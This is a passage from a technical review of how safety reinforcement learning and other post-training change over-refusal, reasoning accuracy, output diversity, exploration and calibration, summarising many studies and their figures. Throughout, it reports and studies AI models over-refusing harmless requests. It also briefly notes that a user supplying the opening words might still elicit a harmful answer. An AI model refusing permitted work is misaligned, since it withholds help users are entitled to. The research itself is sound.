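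The choice of reward can determine whether refusing a harmless question scores higher than answering it. Suppose a refusal scores 1 for safety, 0 for utility and 1 for honesty, and a helpful answer scores 0.9 on all three. If only safety counts, the refusal scores higher, 1 to 0.9. For benign prompts, Chen and colleagues use the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores, which gives the refusal 0.67 and the helpful answer 0.9.

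In the last four versions, about half of the responses to harmful prompts were safe, yet over-refusal ranged from 14.4 to 1.2 per cent. The same improvement on harmful prompts can therefore come with very different amounts of over-refusal, depending on the training recipe. This is evidence against the idea that safety training inevitably causes general narrowing. It is also evidence against purely targeted suppression, because the model stayed helpful only after the developers added something to protect harmless requests.

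A second safety RL experiment showed the same dependence, with much higher refusal rates. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model used in the AttaQ experiment. After a short supervised stage, they used GRPO with rewards for recognising harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful advice. Averaged over three sets of harmless requests that look dangerous, over-refusal rose from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent. They then added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, with rewards for recognising them as harmless and answering them well. Over-refusal fell to 22.3 per cent, and the average safety score dropped from 99.0 to 96.1.

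The version that refused nearly half of these requests had also trained on harmless prompts, but these were mathematics, coding and general knowledge problems. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 93.1 per cent, up from 92.8 before training. Good mathematics scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model still answers harmless questions that sound dangerous. The same caution applies to the scores Jia and colleagues relied on.

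Sun and colleagues had protected the model's reasoning directly. To a first approximation, a safety update changes reasoning performance by η⟨g_s, g_r⟩, where η is the learning rate and g_s and g_r are the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses. If the gradients conflict, this product is negative and reasoning gets worse. Their method removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

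For example, if g_s = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2), the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). Accuracy on MATH-500 was 93.1 per cent with this correction and 90.6 per cent without it. But the correction protects only the tasks used to compute g_r. A question about killing a Python process contributes to g_r only if the developers include questions like it in the training data.

### The safety tax

Researchers had already noticed that supervised safety training could weaken reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. One dataset, DirectRefusal, used a short, fixed reasoning passage and then a refusal. The other, a sample from SafeChain, used long reasoning written by another model.

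| Version of s1.1-32B | Harmful responses | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

After training on DirectRefusal, the model was worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B-Instruct, the model it was built from, which scored 40.8 per cent before any reasoning training. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But neither dataset contained harmless requests, so the training did not reward the model for continuing to reason at length.

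The loss of reasoning accuracy also depends on how the training is done. When Chen and colleagues used DirectRefusal as a supervised baseline, none of their four models lost more than 4.7 points, and one, Qwen3-8B, gained 1.9. They updated only small matrices added to the attention layers, whereas Huang and colleagues updated every weight at five times the learning rate. Over-refusal in Chen's models still rose sharply, to between 32 and 50 per cent, so a model can avoid most of the loss in reasoning and yet refuse many harmless questions.

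Later methods try to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including *RPSA*, which freezes the weights most important for reasoning. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead have the model write its own response to a prompt. A frozen copy of the model reads the same response with an extra instruction, which encourages refusal if the prompt is harmful and help if it is harmless. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Like safety RL, the method trains on the model's own samples, but it isn't reinforcement learning because it has no reward.

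The table shows their results averaged over five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The middle column shows ThinkSafe, a supervised method that fine-tunes a model on safe responses the model itself wrote earlier.

| Measure | Before | ThinkSafe | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 54.1% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Reasoning accuracy | 68.3% | 64.8% | 67.9% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
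| Over-refusal on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts | 0.3% | 17.7% | 11.3% |

The loss of reasoning ability almost disappeared, which contradicts the idea that it is unavoidable. Over-refusal remained, and how serious it looks depends on the test. On the 8B DeepSeek model, refusals on XSTest fell to zero, while refusals of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose from 0.5 to 8.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest, so their figures of around 1 per cent could miss refusals of other harmless requests.

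Fu and colleagues also measured where the frozen copy differed from the original model. On 500 harmful prompts, the difference peaked within the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty. It was largest at words that signal compliance, such as "Sure" and "Here". Most of the correction a model needs may therefore lie in a few opening words, but GRPO's updates also reach hundreds of later tokens that have little to do with the decision to refuse.

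### First-token entropy on three kinds of prompt

These experiments count refusals and wrong answers but don't measure entropy on harmless prompts. Kim and Kim measured it in their supervised comparison of training with and without stock refusals. The table gives the average entropy of the response's first token, probably in nats.

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, full responses | Llama-3.1-8B, reasons only | Difference across four models |
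|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (AdvBench) | 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.61 to 1.07 |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest) | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.31 to 0.59 |
| Ordinary (AlpacaEval) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.02 to 0.14 |

Stock refusals lowered entropy most on harmful prompts, about half as much on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and very little on ordinary ones. For two of the four models, the difference on ordinary prompts was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect weakened as prompts became less like the harmful ones in training, so a developer who checks entropy only on ordinary prompts could miss most of the spillover to harmless requests.

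The experiment compares two versions of a model trained in different ways, not a model before and after training, so it doesn't show how much either version changed during training. Part of the gap between the two versions also comes only from the fixed wording of stock refusals.

The version trained on full responses also refused more harmless requests. To find out why, Kim and Kim blanked out the words of a prompt one at a time and recorded how the first-token entropy changed. They inspected 79 XSTest prompts by hand. The version trained on full responses reacted mainly to a risky word, such as "shoot" or "kill", in 61 per cent of them, and mainly to words that carried the meaning of the request in only 9 per cent. The version trained on reasons alone reacted mainly to words that carried the meaning in 99 per cent.

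They then attached the stock refusal only to training responses whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 safety examples. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless questions about shooting, such as where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88 to 72 per cent. With any other chosen word, it stayed at 88 per cent or above. Compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60 to 36 per cent when the word was "money". It also fell to 42 per cent with each of the other four words, so most of the loss did not depend on which word was chosen. Each figure rests on only 50 questions, but the results suggest that refusals can spread both through a shared word and more broadly.

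Moving the stock refusal phrase from the beginning of each training response to the end also helped. Llama complied with 60 per cent of XSTest questions instead of 39 per cent, and its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 4 per cent or below. Developers can therefore reduce over-refusal without removing refusals from the training data.

### Rewarding safe help

A reward can also stop treating refusal as the only safe answer. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, did this for GPT-5. Earlier models such as o3 learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. The new method begins with supervised examples and then uses safety RL with this reward:

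r = h × s

Here s is the safety of the response and h is its helpfulness, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal clearly and offering a safe alternative.

Multiplying helpfulness and safety scores can favor a partial answer to a dual-use request, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses. Detailed instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. General guidance without dangerous details might score 0.7 and 1, for a reward of 0.7. A reward that checks only whether the model refused would give the bare refusal the highest score. Multiplying the scores also discourages refusals of harmless requests, and developers don't have to label those requests in advance, whereas Chen and colleagues did.

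OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, sorted by the user's apparent intent. The cleanest comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training.

| Apparent intent | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness of safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Little change | Small gain |
| Dual-use | Improved | Small gain |
| Malicious | Little change | Gain of over 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4 |

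The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice at least a 2. But human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also found the new method's responses more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent. They rated 90 per cent of its responses safe, against 87 per cent for refusal training. GPT-5's reasoning version was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

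Yuan and colleagues showed that safety RL can allow several kinds of safe response. They did not measure entropy, so their results do not show whether the model's answers stayed varied. Training can still favour one style of safe answer because helpfulness is a graded score.

Rewarding both safety and helpfulness doesn't always work. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO, a form of preference tuning, to train four models that carry out tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks were legitimate but risky, such as freeing disk space without deleting important files. Across all the training runs, safer models tended to be less helpful (R² = 0.77). Models trained on both goals at once fell on the same trend line, even though the training data included behaviour that scored well on both.

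The way Plaut built the combined dataset may partly explain this. Each example paired two attempts at a task. Each attempt's safety and helpfulness scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, were averaged, and the two averages had to differ by at least 2. A perfectly safe but useless attempt averages 1.5, which is too close to every other possible average to be paired. The dataset therefore contained no example in which safe, helpful behaviour beat safe, useless behaviour. OpenAI's reward does distinguish the two, because a safe but useless response gets almost no reward.

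### When certainty is a failure

Suppose a model answers a harmless question 98 per cent of the time and refuses it 2 per cent, and safety RL reverses those figures. The entropy of the choice between answering and refusing stays at 0.14 bits. If the model's answers have 6 bits of entropy and its refusals have 2, total entropy falls from about 6.1 to 2.2 bits. The entropy curve would look the same if the model had instead become more confident in a good answer.

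Kim and Kim's models show that this can happen in practice. On XSTest, the version of Llama with lower first-token entropy failed to comply with 61 per cent of the harmless questions, and the other version with 29 per cent. Judged by entropy alone, the first model would seem more confident, even though it wrongly refused about twice as often.

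## Whether creative variety and exploration are lost

A model can still answer every harmless request but give less varied answers than before. Whether that matters depends on the request, because, as *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out, safety calls for responses that converge, while creative work needs variety. Ten near-identical short stories are of little use to a writer looking for ideas, whereas it does no damage if a model refuses to help with a poisoning in nearly the same words each time.

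If safety RL narrows a model's outputs in general, it should remove variety that users want. Here too, most of the evidence comes from preference tuning and from training on mathematics and code, not from safety RL.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked output variety through the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models with public checkpoints from every stage. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three from the Think line (which reasons before answering), three from the Instruct line (which answers directly), and six called RL-Zero, made by applying reinforcement learning straight to the base model.

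Each model gave 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and programming to fiction and contested political or moral questions. Karouzos and colleagues used four measures of variety:

- Lexical diversity counts distinct word sequences, adjusted for length.
- Semantic diversity represents the meaning of each response as a vector and averages the distance between pairs. Zero means that all the responses say the same thing.
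- Logical diversity uses a classifier to judge whether responses imply or contradict one another.
- The Vendi score turns the semantic distances into an effective number of different responses, from 1 to 16. If the 16 responses form two equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated across them, the score is 2.

The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage added or removed, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

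| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of diversity came before reinforcement learning began. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million examples generated by only two other models, which probably explains its steep early drop. The Instruct line started from the Think line's supervised checkpoint and was trained on examples from more sources, which restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity.

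The RL-Zero result is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model much. But the RL-Zero models also learned less, solving 50 to 61 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 93 per cent for the final Think model. The reward also affected how much diversity remained. RL-Zero models kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following instructions and 88 per cent when rewarded for code that passed tests.

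Averages also hide large losses on particular tasks. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning in the Instruct line removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity in one stage. Safety RL could similarly affect diversity little on average but a lot on prompts like those it trains on. The Olmo 3 experiments can't test this, because the reinforcement learning in both main lines used verifiable tasks and no stage isolated safety.

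Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the Think models' reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply on the harder tasks, but variety did not return. The narrowing therefore lay in what the models had learned rather than in the answer format.

### Variety among right answers

Some loss of variety is desirable. A base model that gets half its answers wrong gives varied responses partly because there are many ways to be wrong. To separate the removal of mistakes from a narrowing of correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared diversity among all 16 responses with diversity among the correct ones. For example, if the first falls by 0.20 and the second by 0.10, half of the loss comes from narrowing and half from removing mistakes.

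| Task | Share of the loss that was genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | Under 10% |

On programming tasks, most of the variety the models lost consisted of broken programs, but on IFEval they lost mainly acceptable answers. It is therefore hard to judge how much harm a fall in total diversity does without sorting the answers by quality.

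These shares depend on the measure. On HumanEval, the semantic measure showed almost no genuine narrowing, yet the Think model's correct programs were more alike in structure than the base model's. The method also needs at least two correct answers per prompt. The base model probably reaches that number mostly on easier prompts, so the comparison may not cover the same prompts for both models.

Variety among correct answers has practical value. In majority voting, a user samples several answers and takes the most common one. Two of the models answered about 49 per cent of a set of algebra problems correctly on the first try, but one model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Majority voting raised the more diverse model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other's by 7.

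### Better stories that are more alike

The conflict between quality and variety is clearest in creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues had the models write 16 stories for each of 500 prompts and measured the stories' semantic diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.240 | 0.276 |
| After DPO | 0.205 | 0.225 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.199 | 0.202 |

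By the Vendi score, the base model's 16 stories amounted to 6.9 different ones, and the final models' stories to about 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. The final models' vocabulary was also more varied, with lexical diversity in the Think line rising from 0.23 to 0.80.

Variety in wording and variety in ideas can thus move in opposite directions, so a steady entropy curve would not show that a model could still write as many different stories.

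Reinforcement learning caused only 2 per cent of the total loss of variety in the Think line and 7 per cent in the Instruct line. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety in fiction, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. None of its rewards concerned writing, so training did not push it to write better stories.

Mohammadi (2024) had earlier blamed alignment more directly in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, which compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. When asked for 100 customer profiles, one at a time, the chat model produced more repetitive names, backgrounds and product reviews. Each model also completed "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, and the chat model's completions formed tight clusters. When Mohammadi moved one of these completions away from the chat model's usual answer, the model tended to return to it.

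The chat model also had lower token entropy, calculated from the five most likely tokens at each position. Mohammadi presented the loss as a trade-off for reducing bias and toxicity. But the chat model had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the loss was due to safety training.

Training can flatten individual stories as well as make stories more alike. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of published stories and compared the continuations with the human originals. They measured how unevenly each story moves between topics, since human writers tend to linger on one subject and then jump to another. On fiction from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness was 8 per cent below the human level in the base model, 15 per cent below after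 supervised fine-tuning and about 22 per cent below at the final checkpoint. Conflict and surprise also decreased, while neutral emotion increased.

As in the smaller Olmo models, much of the change came before reinforcement learning, and the last stage used verifiable rewards. The base model received the raw story while the later versions received an instruction to continue it, so the difference in prompts may explain part of the first drop.

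### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) reached an apparently opposite result in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They argue that variety is useful only among outputs of acceptable quality. For each of 108 open-ended programming tasks, they sampled 32 programs and ran them on the same test inputs. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors, and two programs as different if their outputs differed.

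Shypula and colleagues found that models with preference tuning, especially through reinforcement learning, produced more distinct valid programs than base or supervised models, although their valid programs included more duplicates. For example, suppose a base model writes four valid programs, all different, and a tuned model writes 28 valid programs of 10 different kinds. The tuned model repeats itself far more, but it gives the user 10 usable ideas rather than four.

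Karouzos and colleagues also found that correct answers became less varied. Preference tuning may help a developer who wants many usable programs from a fixed number of samples, but hurt one who already has enough working programs and wants them to differ.

The result for fiction depends more on how the score weighs quality. Shypula and colleagues multiplied the quality of both stories in a pair by the difference between them:

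d = q₁ × q₂ × (1 − s)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the stories' quality scores and s is their similarity, all between 0 and 1. Two poor but very different stories (q₁ = q₂ = 0.3, s = 0.1) score 0.08, while two good but similar ones (q₁ = q₂ = 0.8, s = 0.6) score 0.26. The second pair counts as about three times as diverse because its stories are better, even though they differ less than half as much.

On this score, preference-tuned models beat both base and supervised models on 100 writing prompts, but their diversity was much lower when measured without the quality terms. A better model can therefore offer more good material overall, but this does not show that training preserved the base model's variety.

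### Forks in the reasoning

Exploration needs variety at particular tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning about AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. Many of the high-entropy tokens, which the researchers call forking tokens, were words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can take a different direction.

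To test whether the forks mattered, they changed the sampling temperature separately at forking tokens and at other tokens. Lowering it at the forks hurt accuracy more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, such as in the middle of a word or formula, where it could make the model write nonsense.

They then trained models on mathematics using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7 per cent accuracy on six tests, compared with 66.6 per cent when trained on every token. An 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way. Training on only the other four-fifths worked much worse.

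In these runs, reinforcement learning did not remove the points where the text could continue in several ways. After 1,360 steps on a 14-billion-parameter model, 87 per cent of the most uncertain positions were the same as in the base model, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Entropy rose most where it was already high. Wang and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty and a looser limit on increases in probability.

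The result shows that training can make a model more accurate without making it more certain at the points where it chooses a direction. In the AttaQ experiment, safety RL slightly lowered entropy at similar words on AIME24. However, Jia and colleagues reported only accuracy on that benchmark and did not report whether extra attempts still found new solutions.

### The dispute over Pass@k

Pass@k measures exploration by its results. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, it equals

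1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training cuts the chance per attempt to 0.01 per cent, the chance over 256 attempts falls to 2.5 per cent, but first-try accuracy barely changes.

Yue and colleagues (2025) started a dispute by comparing models before and after RLVR on this measure. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models scored higher with 256. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find. Others attributed the result to the measure or to too little training.

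*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether such crossings were statistically sound. Estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each point cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang instead calculated error bands for the whole curve and accepted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some small k and clearly behind at a larger one.

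Of nine public models tested with response limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one narrowly met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for running several tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. The curves for all four appeared to cross, but three of the crossings could have been due to chance.

The response limit distorted the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31 per cent of its attempts and its trained version in 12 per cent, and every unfinished answer counted as wrong. The same pair showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. Yang therefore ran a cleaner test at about 32,000 tokens, with 1,060 competition problems and 128 attempts at each.

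| Model after RLVR | Change with one attempt | Change with 128 attempts | Clear crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The effect is thus real but small, and far from universal. Two AIME problems show how it arises. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Average first-try accuracy on the pair rose from 11 to 41 per cent, while the number of problems solved at least once fell from two to one.

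On average, training improved the model's chances of solving hard problems. The losses came from the 2 to 3 per cent of previously solvable problems on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer. Giving the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning did not help on most of these problems. In Yang's own training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, all four GRPO versions fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096 attempts. A version with supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

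A theoretical paper, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), argues that, given enough attempts, the base model must overtake any version whose first-try accuracy RLVR has improved. The proof depends on an assumption about the hardest problems, and the base model need not overtake the trained one if the trained model keeps a good alternative route to their answers. This allows for results like those of the two 7-billion-parameter models, though their base models might still overtake them beyond the 128 attempts tested.

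All of this work concerns mathematics and code. For harmful requests, the aim is the opposite, because losing rare harmful answers would be a success.

### Openings a model stops using

A model might stop finding a solution because it no longer starts correctly, or because it can no longer finish after a correct start. Zhou and Li (2026) distinguished these possibilities in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can reach 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so the researchers knew which ones a model had missed.

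The study covers one model trained with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and another trained with GRPO. Both were rewarded for correct answers, and the reward had no safety component.

| Checkpoint | Correct on first try | Solved within 256 tries | Share of all solutions found in 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
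| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The range of solutions the model found widened early in the PPO run and then narrowed. The early gain came largely from learning the answer format, since the base model rarely wrote a valid answer. By step 275, the model was much more accurate on the first try but found only a third as many solutions as at step 50. Even on the 58 problems it could solve at both steps, the share of solutions it found fell from 56 to 29 per cent.

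Zhou and Li split the chance of solving a puzzle in a particular way into two factors:

P(solve by this route) = P(start the route) × P(finish it, once started)

A route here means the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". When measured on known solutions with teacher forcing, the PPO model's log-probability had fallen by 4.50 nats per token before the first operation but by only 0.28 nats afterwards. The probability per token therefore fell by a factor of about 90 at the start and 1.3 later.

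At step 275, the model completed a chosen route 21 per cent of the time when given the opening, compared with 2 per cent without it. For 28 routes that it had used at step 50 but never took in 320 tries at step 275, it succeeded 53 per cent of the time when given the first number and operation. The model could still use these routes but had almost stopped starting them.

This contrasts with Yang's locked problems, where even long stretches of correct reasoning usually didn't lead to a solution. Countdown needs only a few more tokens after the opening, whereas a competition problem leaves many later chances to go wrong. Zhou and Li also found that finishing was less reliable when more reasoning remained.

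Because the narrowing occurred near the start, the researchers tried to reverse it there. Asking the model for a different method hardly helped. Blending the weights of some of its later layers with those from step 50 raised the share of solutions found with 64 tries per problem from 11.1 to 15.2 per cent, without reducing first-try accuracy.

Zhou and Li found the same narrowing in ordinary mathematics when they compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RLVR. Across six tests, the share of distinct calculation sequences fell from 78 to 44 per cent, while accuracy within 64 tries stayed at about 76 per cent. On one word problem, 10 of the base model's 59 correct solutions worked backwards from the final number. None of the trained model's 64 attempts did, although it still got the answer right.

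Olmo 3 kept much more of its variety. Between DPO and the end of reinforcement learning, its first-try accuracy rose from 51 to 61 per cent, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 nats. This fits the small effect of reinforcement learning that Karouzos and colleagues measured in the same model family. However, their semantic measure compares final answers, so it could miss a loss of variety in the calculations that lead to the same answer.

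If safety RL also acts mainly on openings, a model might stop starting harmful answers without losing the ability to finish them. Fu and colleagues' self-distillation results offer some support for this, since the correction on harmful prompts was strongest in the opening words. A user who supplied the opening could then still get the harmful answer, but Countdown cannot show whether this happens.

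### Evidence from safety rewards

None of the safety RL experiments described so far compared the variety of a model's stories, or its Pass@k on harmless problems, before and after training. According to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), there has been too little research on how to make AI safe without making its output more uniform.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, started from a supervised version of LLaMA-7B and applied PPO with a reward model that covered both general instructions and safety. The training data contained 9,686 instruction examples and 10,796 safety examples. They then sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured diversity in three ways.

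The combined diversity score was similar across training methods, but the measure based on sentence meaning showed that alignment generally reduced variety compared with supervised tuning. PPO and DPO also produced the safest models. Because the reward mixed two goals and the comparison did not include a PPO model trained on the instruction data alone, it is unclear how much of the lost variety, if any, the safety examples caused.

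The variety a model starts with also affects how well safety RL works. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) compared three strengths of supervised training before safety RL. The middle setting led to the best balance between safety and refusals, which the researchers attribute to the diversity it left for RL to use. The lightest setting led to the worst balance, so keeping a model close to its starting point was not enough. The experiment did not measure how much variety remained after safety RL.

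Losing variety too early could leave the model without a safe response to some harmful requests. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's answers to math questions it can solve become less varied, its attempts at unsolved questions do too. In safety RL, an unsolved question corresponds to a request for which every sampled response is unsafe, so GRPO gets no direction from the reward. If training on easier requests made the model's responses to these requests less varied, it might never sample the first safe response that training needs. The safe example responses that Chen and colleagues added to GRPO would help in that case, because the model would not have to find a safe response by itself.

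## Whether calibration gets worse

If safety RL only suppresses harmful branches, a model's confidence in its factual answers should not change. If it narrows the model's output distribution in general, confidence should rise on all kinds of questions, whether or not the model has learned anything. Entropy alone can't show whether the extra confidence is justified, because calibration also depends on which answers are right.

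### Earned and unearned certainty

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with two possible answers. Its confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it prefers. Before training, it is 60 per cent confident in each preferred answer, and seven of the ten are right, so it is slightly underconfident. Training then raises its confidence to 90 per cent, with one of two results:

| | Before training | Model learns two more answers | Model learns nothing |
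|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each answer | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Right answers out of ten | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 10 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| Entropy per question | 0.97 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

Entropy falls by exactly the same amount in both cases, but calibration improves in one and worsens in the other.

The usual measure of this gap is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

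ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, the model that learned two more answers is perfectly calibrated, but it is as confident in its one wrong answer as in its nine right ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two, as the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

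Rewarding right answers encourages overconfidence. Suppose a model faces many questions that it can't tell apart, and one of two possible answers is right for 70 per cent of them. If the model gives that answer with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. Pretraining instead minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which is lowest on average when p is 0.7. A KL penalty only weakens this effect. If the model starts at 70 per cent and β is 0.1, the optimal policy still gives the answer 99 per cent of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, which also encourages overconfidence.

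### Why base models are calibrated over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its confidence is 70 per cent, the largest group is right 70 per cent of the time.

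Base models learn only to predict the next token, so it is surprising that they should be calibrated over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it in three steps:

1. Suppose a model is right on only 60 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 70 per cent. Moving some probability away from the largest group would lower its log loss, by about 0.02 nats per question. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help.
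2. Pretraining should already have made any such improvement that is easy to learn.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will divide among the possible meanings.

The paper proves the first step in full and supports the other two with weaker results and an experiment. In the experiment, a small add-on was trained to predict each model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also better calibrated.

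In more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This included models with under a billion parameters, so good calibration did not require a capable model.

### What later training does to calibration

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO or reinforcement learning, because neither minimises log loss. Many of the chat models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The clearest comparison was within the Zephyr family, where the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated but the DPO version was not. Liu had also studied this family and found that most of the fall in token entropy came at the DPO stage. Entropy therefore fell as calibration got worse, although this was in general preference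 tuning rather than safety RL.

Step-by-step reasoning also makes models miscalibrated in mathematics, often in the opposite direction. When base models reasoned through GSM8K problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If 60 per cent of samples agree on an answer that is always right, the model is underconfident by 40 percentage points, and a fall in entropy would improve its calibration. Chat models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder competition problems. The same fall in entropy could therefore improve calibration on easy problems and worsen it on hard ones.

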